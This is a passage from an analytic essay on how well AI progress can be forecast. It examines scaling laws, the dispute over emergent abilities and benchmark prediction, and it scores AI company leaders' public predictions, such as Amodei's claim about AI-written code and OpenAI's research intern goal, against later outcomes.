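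The choice of formula therefore matters a lot when extrapolating far. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas by fitting them to low-compute runs and predicting the loss of 112 high-compute ones. The best had an average error of 0.6%. The widely used Chinchilla formula, which has separate terms for model size and amount of data, had an error 3.9 times as large, or about 2.3%. Because loss changes slowly with compute, an error of 2.3% at a loss of 1.26 on the invented curve above is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of about three.

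Developers can also estimate larger models' performance from very small ones, if they tune the small models carefully. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters, but advises care in extrapolating them. Earlier researchers had found such estimates unreliable and hard to reproduce.

### The GPT-4 predictions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the clearest published case. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the formula above to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It based the prediction on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute and used no partial results from GPT-4's run. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

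OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For this it used

−E[ln(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are fitted constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI graphed, and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

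OpenAI says it registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. But it published the predictions together with the results, so outsiders cannot verify this timing.

The excluded problems are a more serious limitation. The method needs a measurable pass rate for each small model, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. This leaves out problems that only a large model can solve, which are the ones that matter most for predicting new abilities.

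OpenAI gave a task called "hindsight neglect" as its example of an ability that is hard to predict. The model reads how a bet turned out, then has to judge whether the bet was a good decision given the odds. Among earlier models, accuracy fell as size increased, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for more capabilities before future large runs, and hoped that other developers would do the same.

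### Why predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

Loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, while an ability often depends on getting many particular tokens right in a row. For example, an answer might take ten steps and be correct only if every step is. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-step accuracy to the power of ten.

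| Accuracy per step | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten steps are right | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 8 percentage points to the success rate, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24. Below 0.7, improvements barely change the success rate. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.5 gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. A model at 0.4 will almost certainly score zero too, so the test will probably show no difference between them.

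A developer who can measure these tiny success rates can still make a forecast, because the logarithm of the success rate is ten times the logarithm of the per-step accuracy. If one logarithm follows a power law, so does the other. This helps explain why OpenAI worked with the logarithm of the pass rate and why it needed so many attempts at each problem.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that, across 19 models, scores on a Korean reasoning test stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, then rose suddenly. A regression fitted to all but the five best models correctly predicted those five models' performance on every intermediate step but not on the final one. In one part of the test the final step is a simple division, so errors that build up over the earlier steps explain the sudden rise better than a new ability does.

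### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether large models acquire some abilities suddenly. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that a model's general performance can be predictable while its specific abilities are not. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. In one of their examples, adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. They warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

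*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper argued that, by this definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. It collected dozens of examples.

A lack of improvement as models grow can mislead even their developers, as happened with a test called Word in Context. When given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test at any size. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the proposed change.

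Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. They used the same reasoning as in the ten-step example, with tokens in place of steps, and supported it with several tests:

- More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.
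- When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the same answers showed steady improvement with size.
- When they added more test questions, even the small models turned out to be better than chance at arithmetic.
- Google's LaMDA models no longer showed jumps on the multiple-choice tasks they examined when they used the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability on the correct option.

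They also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable scoring rule. This is good evidence that scoring can create a jump, but it can't prove that scoring created all of them. Their formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they acknowledge is not true.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise. They also noted that many of their examples were classification tasks, which don't require long answers where errors could build up.

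Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probabilities that models assign to wrong options. For example, a model might assign 30% to the correct option and 35% to the most likely wrong one, and so answer incorrectly. A larger model that assigned them 36% and 34% would answer correctly, but one that assigned them 36% and 40% would still be wrong, despite the same improvement on the correct option. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

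*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, made the main counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. Du and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size, and concluded that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If they are right, a developer who knows the threshold can work out how much compute a planned model needs to pass it, but finding the threshold requires a model that has already passed it.

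The dispute is not settled. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for some genuine discontinuities, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The two sides are closer on forecasting than they seem. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many jumps do not require a sudden change in the model, but people who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right, and for them the jump from 8% to 80% is real. A smoother measure helps forecasters only if they choose it in advance and know how scores on it translate into the share of fully correct answers. Using a smoother measure also doesn't obviously explain a reversal like the one on hindsight neglect.

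*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) tested programs that learned to predict BIG-Bench scores from other models' results. Overestimates were a common error, and in several cases the programs predicted an emergent ability, or sudden jump in performance, that did not appear. The programs did better when they had data on similar tasks or related models.

### Predicting benchmark scores

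Developers have since tried to predict benchmark scores by adding a second step. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Using small models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs, Meta first related compute to the probability that models gave to the correct answers on a benchmark. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the benchmark score, adding data from its older and larger Llama 2 models.

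The final run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, about 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs. The forecast was only slightly too low on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. This is impressive for such a large extrapolation, but it is one benchmark, and a fairly easy one. The model scored 96.9% on it after further training to follow instructions. An S-shaped curve is almost flat that close to the maximum, so even a large error in the first step would have changed the forecast very little.

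Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the errors of the two steps compound, and that it is better to predict the score directly from compute. Their formula is

−ln Q = A ÷ C^α

where Q is the score, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. It has the same form as OpenAI's formula for HumanEval. If a model's score rises from 20% to 30% when compute increases tenfold, the formula gives about 41% after another tenfold increase and 51% after one more.

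The Apple team fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It was smallest on SciQ, a science test, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points. To reduce noise, the team left out models that scored less than five points above chance. This is sensible for fitting a curve, but it means the method can be used only once an ability has started to show.

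Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores fell, went up and down, showed no trend, were very noisy or rose suddenly.

Small differences in how researchers run a test can also change the result, as can the text they use to measure loss. As loss fell, one group's models improved steadily on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, while another group's got better and then worse, or worse and then better. The two groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. In another case, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two sets of training data looked better for a question-answering test.

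Part of the disagreement is about what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation and treated S-shaped curves as hard to extrapolate, whereas the Apple formula can describe an S-shape. The Apple team also chose popular benchmarks, kept the training method fixed, and extrapolated over a fairly short distance. Its results show what a developer can do with full control of the experiment and a test whose scores change predictably. They don't show that scores on a new test will be predictable, and Lourie and colleagues give good reasons to check each test separately.

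### Forecasting from other developers' models

Outsiders usually can't afford to train a series of models, but they can test the ones that developers have released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built scaling laws from about 100 such models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. In one analysis of 77 models on standard benchmarks, a single measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three measures together accounted for about 97%. General ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute within each family of models, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

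Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves relating these measures to harder tests. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. They also used small models to predict scores on several tasks said to show emergent abilities. GPT-4 was already available, so they were testing their predictions against known results, but they registered their fitted curves so that others could check them against future models.

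This method translates one set of scores into another. To predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, Ruan and colleagues needed its scores on ordinary benchmarks, which nobody has before a model exists. The trend forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, used earlier as a baseline, avoided this problem by starting from the release date. They had compared that route with five others on past results for leading models, with these typical errors in percentage points:

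| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through general ability, measured across benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Through users' votes on Chatbot Arena | 19.7 | 9.5 |

Release date gave better predictions than compute on both two-step routes. Pimpale and colleagues suggest this is because release date reflects improvements in training methods as well as growth in compute, while a scaling law in compute reflects only compute growth. The differences are uncertain because there were few leading models to test.

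Their agent forecasts had very wide ranges. They expected AI to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. AI did so by the end of 2025, about a year earlier than their central estimate. They had warned that their data came almost entirely from models that improved through more training on text, and that progress could be faster if developers found better ways to use compute while a model is answering.

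### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers' software rewards successful attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a scaling law for this stage:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway between R₀ and A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

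Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one chip). A curve fitted to results from the first 50,000 hours closely matched the later results. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours matched results up to 45,000 hours. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curves forecast how well training will go, and only indirectly forecast wider abilities.

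The ceiling also depends on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods looked better than others in short runs but worse when Khatri and colleagues extended the methods' curves. A developer therefore has to fit a new curve after each important change to the method.

Later work supports only modest extrapolation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that predictions are highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and average scores, but vary more for coding and planning. It also notes that most training runs stop long before the ceiling becomes visible. Many researchers therefore fit a straight line to scores against the logarithm of compute, although the line can't continue forever because scores have a maximum. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling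 laws do not exist for every task, based on results from the video game Craftax, where the best results for a given amount of compute did not follow one line throughout training. This may not apply to language models, but it is a reason not to assume that a new kind of task will follow a familiar curve.

The published predictions cover very different distances.

| Prediction | Increase in compute | Reported accuracy |
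|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss (OpenAI) | At least 10,000 times | High |
| GPT-4's coding results (OpenAI) | At least 1,000 times | High for most groups of problems |
| Llama 3's ARC Challenge score (Meta) | About 3,800 times | Slightly too low |
| Scores on 12 benchmarks (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 times | Average error of 2.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning (Khatri and colleagues) | 2 to 2.8 times | Close match |

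Doubling compute is a small increase in this field. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. No published work shows that a developer could have predicted o3's abilities from runs the size of o1's.

A model can use more test-time compute, the calculation it does while answering a question, by trying several times. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to predict the share of HumanEval problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. The average error was 2.8 points for larger models and more attempts than they had used to fit the formula. A correct attempt is useful only if someone can tell which one it is, which is often possible for code by running it.

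Developers can also let a model reason for longer. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses one general formula to extend a published curve showing how a model's error rate on a mathematics competition changes as it reasons for longer, and the extension fits well. This shows that such curves can be regular for a given model, but not how much more a new model would gain from the same extra reasoning.

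### What these predictions leave out

All of these forecasts are conditional on a developer training a model with a certain method, certain data and a certain amount of compute. They cover how well the model will perform, but not when the developer will train it.

Using a scaling law to predict a date also requires a forecast of how fast compute will grow. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes about seven and a half years, but it would take five if compute doubled every six months. Even a perfect scaling law could therefore give a date that is wrong by years. Developers know their own plans for the next run, but not necessarily their competitors' plans or their own budget several years ahead.

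A scaling law also can't predict a new training method, because it describes how one method improves with scale. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* reviews an outsider's forecasts based on scaling. It says the forecasts' biggest limitation was that they neglected algorithmic advances, and gives GPT-4's ability to accept images as an example.

The software around a model can matter as much as its training. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple agent program, while the best public program got 62.2% with the same model and therefore the same loss.

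Finally, developers can only extrapolate scores on tests that exist. Ganguli and colleagues note that people may not discover an ability until someone gives the model the right input, sometimes long after the model's release. Insiders also struggle to describe what a lower loss will bring. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes a speaker who said that test loss is predictable, but lower loss makes a model more intelligent in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

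## Checking company leaders' public predictions

The heads of AI companies can see their researchers' extrapolations and results from unreleased models. But their public predictions are mostly remarks in interviews and posts, often without a probability or a rule for judging whether they came true, so anyone scoring them usually has to work out what they meant first.

### Amodei on AI-written code

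Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made one of the best-known of these predictions on 10 March 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

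Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code by 10 September 2025. He said only that it "may" be writing essentially all code by 10 March 2026, so a miss on that prediction counts much less against him. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share of it, so his words can be read in at least three ways.

The Information took him to mean 90% of all code. Nobody has a full count, but the partial figures are far lower. Nolan (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive put the share at his company at about 30% in April 2025. She also cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Amplifying (2026) sampled 1,990 proposed code changes on GitHub and found a visible sign of an AI agent on 17.8%, which is an undercount because AI-written code often carries no such sign.

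Merged code is code that a company has accepted into a shared code base. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months after the prediction, estimates that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams but nearer 50% across the company. The estimate is rough because it relies on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees.

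One reading of Amodei's prediction counts any useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Redwood Research thought AI's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% on this reading, but doubted that most people had understood Amodei this way.

Amodei gave no probability, but Redwood Research suggests treating his prediction as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. The scores below use that probability, and lower scores are better.

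| Reading | AI's share in autumn 2025 | 90% in time? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code | Perhaps 30% | No | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | No | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| Any useful code at Anthropic | Nearer 90% than 50% | Possibly | 0.12 if yes | 0.43 if yes |

A prediction made with 65% confidence has a 35% chance of failing, so even a clear miss is only weak evidence against the forecaster. The Redwood Research author had expected the prediction to fail, and estimated gaining a little over one bit of credit relative to Amodei. One bit is a factor of two, which implies that the author gave failure a little over twice that 35% chance, and success a little under 30%.

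*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of graded forecasts, also marks the prediction false, partly on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. That is a fair criticism of the prediction's usefulness but not a good reason to mark it false, since Amodei was predicting a share of the code and lines are the obvious way to count code.

### Amodei's defence and the share in 2026

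In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said the prediction was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research blames Amodei more than the journalists who reported only his first answer, because he did not clearly correct it.

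He defended the prediction again in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The transcript, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, has him saying that it came true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but that it was "a very weak criterion". He listed several harder ones:

1. AI writes all the lines of code.
2. AI does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up computer systems.
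3. AI does all of those tasks.
4. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He said people had wrongly taken him to be predicting the last of these. The 2025 transcript supports him, since in it he described work that programmers would still do. But "at some places" is much weaker than his original claim, because almost any forecast about a new technology comes true somewhere before it does in general. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* calls the prediction "still clearly wrong".

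Anthropic's own 2026 figures for merged code are also below 90%. In January, Boris Cherny, the head of its coding product Claude Code, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but a spokesperson gave Nolan a range of 70% to 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share of merged code at "more than 80%" in May, up from low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* explains that its headline figure is an estimate by the company's leadership that includes scripts and experimental code.

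On the loosest reading, the 90% prediction came true by June 2026 at the latest, and possibly on time. For merged code, it was at least several months late. The prediction of "essentially all" code by March 2026 did not come true. Redwood Research had estimated that a reasonable version of the 90% claim would take 9 to 15 months. That range ended in June 2026, so this estimate may also have been slightly too early.

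Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) suggests that the prediction may well have come true if it is read as covering all code. The post was written at the twelve-month deadline by a blogger who had expected to laugh at the prediction. He argues that AI may have been writing over 90% of all new lines by then because people use it to create programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers still write 100 lines and AI adds 900 lines of new software, AI's share is 90% even though it has replaced none of their work. The blogger's estimate is an impression with no count behind it, but the example shows why a share of lines is a poor guide to how much work AI has taken over.

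The same problem affects Anthropic's figures. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Among 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. As of August, the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

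### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these aims the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

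On 6 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence it published includes the following:

- **Spending.** The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on coding agents by mid-August, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.
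- **Running time.** Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, total agent time had been below human time.
- **Experiments.** The number per researcher running them reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though the computing power available had also grown a lot.
- **Success.** Agents generally succeeded more often between January and July, at several levels of difficulty. An AI classifier did the grading and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.
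- **Human help.** Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

Most of this measures how much researchers use agents. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 figure as days of "research output", but OpenAI measured running time, and an agent can run for a day without producing anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

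The results on success and human help are more relevant. Needing help doesn't disqualify the system, because human interns also work under direction and ask questions. But OpenAI's definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on help, so people could disagree about whether a system that completes one three-day task in ten meets it. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged whether it had succeeded.

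The prediction therefore resolves as "yes" under OpenAI's definition, but nobody outside the company can resolve it from the published figures. Even a clear "yes" would be weak evidence about calibration, since "plausible" might mean 30%, which would give a Brier score of 0.49, or 80%, which would give 0.04.

### How goals differ from forecasts

Company leaders can influence whether their predictions about their own work come true. OpenAI could move staff and computing power to its research intern if the work fell behind, and it could choose a date it already expected to meet. Reaching the goal is stronger evidence that the company can carry out its plans than that its leaders can foresee progress they don't control, such as what competitors will build or how quickly customers will adopt the technology. Missing a goal can be equally uninformative about their foresight, because companies sometimes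 set targets they expect to miss in order to push their staff.

Amodei's coding prediction was also partly a goal, at least if it is read as being about Anthropic. Redwood Research points out that employees may use AI as much as possible to learn how to work with it and to test their own product, which raises the share of AI-written code without raising output to match. He had much less influence over the share of code that AI writes outside Anthropic, where his prediction did worst.

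Outsiders can still turn a company's goals into forecasts if they have a complete record of its past goals. Suppose a company has announced 20 goals and, in an outsider's judgement, met 12 of them on time. A reasonable starting forecast is a 60% chance that it will meet its next goal on time, whatever its leaders privately believe. The record has to include goals that the company quietly dropped, or the estimate will be too high.

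### Other predictions with deadlines

In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judges this mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate. If "smarter" refers to general ability, "false" is the better verdict, because no AI at the end of 2025 could match people across the full range of what they do.

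In 2025 Musk predicted that AI would be "smarter than any human at anything", possibly that year and otherwise "next year for sure". If he meant certainty and was wrong, a logarithmic scoring rule would give him an infinite penalty. In August 2026, Cotra judged that AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) reports that Musk has also given xAI's Grok-5 model a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, a less demanding milestone. That is hard to reconcile with "for sure", even though the 10% concerns only one model.

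Altman's next prediction was more careful. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Intelligibberish gave this four out of ten, citing a figure from the research firm Gartner that 74% of companies were still struggling to take AI beyond trial projects. But that figure doesn't measure output, and Altman didn't say how many companies he meant. At Anthropic, the amount of merged code per engineer began to rise in 2025 after four flat years, as Claude started running code itself. The prediction was about right for companies like Anthropic but premature for most others.

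OpenAI was far too cautious about scientific discovery, even though it based its prediction on its own unpublished research progress. In 2025 it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its own model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, more than a year before 2028.

Amodei underestimated Anthropic's revenue growth. In February 2026, he guessed that it would slow somewhat during the year. Revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached $9 billion to $10 billion by the end of 2025. At that rate, annualised revenue would have been around $53 billion by the end of September 2026. Todd's figure for that month is about $65 billion, so growth had sped up.

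Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for eight-hour days by mid-2026. Whether this came true depends on the required success rate. METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

### Todd's six-to-18-month rule

Todd reviewed AI forecasts and found that most predicted slower progress than occurred. The main exception was company leaders, whose forecasts he judged slightly too optimistic. He wrote that someone who assumed that what leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

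The rule allows a prediction to take up to three times as long as its maker expected. The predictions above give mixed support.

| Prediction | Expected | What happened | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of merged code at Anthropic | Within 6 months | More than 80% after 14 months | Unclear |
| 90% of all code | Within 6 months | No reliable count | Unclear |
| Research intern | Within 11 months | On time, by OpenAI's own measurements | Yes |
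| Eight-hour tasks | By mid-2026 | On time at 50% success | Yes |
| AI smarter than any human | In 2025 | Not by the end of 2025 | Not yet settled |
| Significant discoveries | 2028 or later | September 2026 | No, early |

The 18 months for the coding prediction ended in September 2026. In its August report, Anthropic said only that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code, which doesn't show whether the share had reached 90%. The rule works best for narrow predictions about coding and research, over about a year or less. It doesn't account for results that arrive early, as they did in mathematics.

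The rule also becomes very loose over longer periods. Altman's target of an AI researcher by March 2028 was 29 months away when he announced it. Three times that is 87 months, so any date up to January 2033 would satisfy the rule. Nobody has yet tested the rule on a prediction that long.

*2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 predictions about 2025 from company leaders, researchers and commentators. Ten were false to some degree, and nine of those overestimated AI. The only fully correct one came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks. Todd found the opposite pattern, so the answer could depend on which predictions are chosen.

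Both conclusions can be right because they are based on different people's predictions. In the panels and surveys that Todd used, everyone answered the same questions. The 12 predictions are a convenience sample, and their compiler notes that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results. Only two of the 12, by Musk and Amodei, came from heads of leading AI companies, so the sample is weak evidence about leaders as a group.

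A forecast marked "false" can still be useful. In one of the nine overestimates, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. AI first solved one in September 2026, about eight months after the deadline. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 were wrong by decades, but nobody could have marked their forecast wrong at the end of 2025.

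The predictions in the table are a selection too, mostly of well-known remarks with unusually clear deadlines. A proper test of Todd's rule would also have to include the leaders' less notable predictions.

### Was it hype?

AI companies benefit when investors and customers expect fast progress. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, published its figure of more than 80% while preparing to sell shares to the public. Redwood Research sees Amodei's prediction as some evidence of hype, but worries more about his failure to admit that it was wrong. Anthropic asks the public to trust what it says about dangerous capabilities, and Amodei had a commercial reason to say his prediction had come true.

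Predicting the right direction, the usual defence of leaders' forecasts, shows little by itself because hardly anyone expected AI to write less code. The size of the change is a better test. If AI wrote 3% of merged code at Anthropic when Amodei spoke and 50% seven months later, his forecast of 90% was 40 percentage points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been 47 points too low. In log-odds the errors are 2.2 and 3.5, so Amodei's error was 37% smaller than that of the no-change forecast, which gives him a skill score of 0.37.

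Hype alone also doesn't explain the cautious predictions, because OpenAI had a strong commercial incentive to promise major discoveries in 2026, and Amodei had a strong incentive to promise investors another year of tenfold growth.

His spending is harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that when Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy more computing power if a "country of geniuses" was so close, Amodei replied that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. His caution might mean that he doubts his own dates, but it would also be sensible if he believes them, because a company that commits to huge costs can go bankrupt if revenue arrives a year late.

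Carelessness explains some of the errors at least as well as salesmanship does. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineers' work from start to finish. A month later he told Patel that AI would be able to do such work in "one or two years". Together, the two remarks give dates ranging from July 2026 to February 2028, and neither was precise enough to treat as a considered forecast.

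## Comparing developers with outsiders

The published record can't settle whether AI developers were better calibrated than outsiders, because the developers' predictions scored so far rarely included probabilities. Developers did learn of some results earlier, which helps with forecasts for the next few months.

### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, developers and outsiders would answer the same questions on the same dates, and both would give probabilities or ranges. The main sets of forecasts only partly meet these conditions.

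| Forecasts | Same questions for everyone | Answered within | Probabilities or ranges | Separate results for lab staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 persuasion tournament | Yes | About four months | Yes | No |
| AI Digest survey | Yes | Seven weeks | Yes | No |
| LEAP | Yes | A few weeks per round | Yes | No, only for industry as a whole |
| Company leaders' remarks | No | Years | Rarely | Yes |
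| OpenAI's GPT-4 predictions | No | No outsiders took part | No | Yes |

LEAP comes closest to comparing developers with outsiders, but its comparisons group the 20 members from leading AI companies and Nvidia with everyone else from industry.

The test would also need many questions. If insiders gave 70% to events that happen 70% of the time, and outsiders gave them 50%, the insiders' average logarithmic score would be better by only about 0.08. Scores on single questions vary so much that it would take about 90 unrelated questions for this difference to reach twice its standard error.

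Forecast errors on different questions about AI are usually correlated. If progress in a given year is faster than everyone expected, the more optimistic group will do better on nearly all of that year's questions. Under the pooling formula given earlier, any number of questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 carry no more information than two independent questions. A fair test therefore has to run for several years, preferably including some in which progress is disappointing.

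### The case for insiders

Developers see their models' results before release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4. A six-month lead helps most with short forecasts, because it halves the length of a one-year forecast but shortens a ten-year forecast by only 5%.

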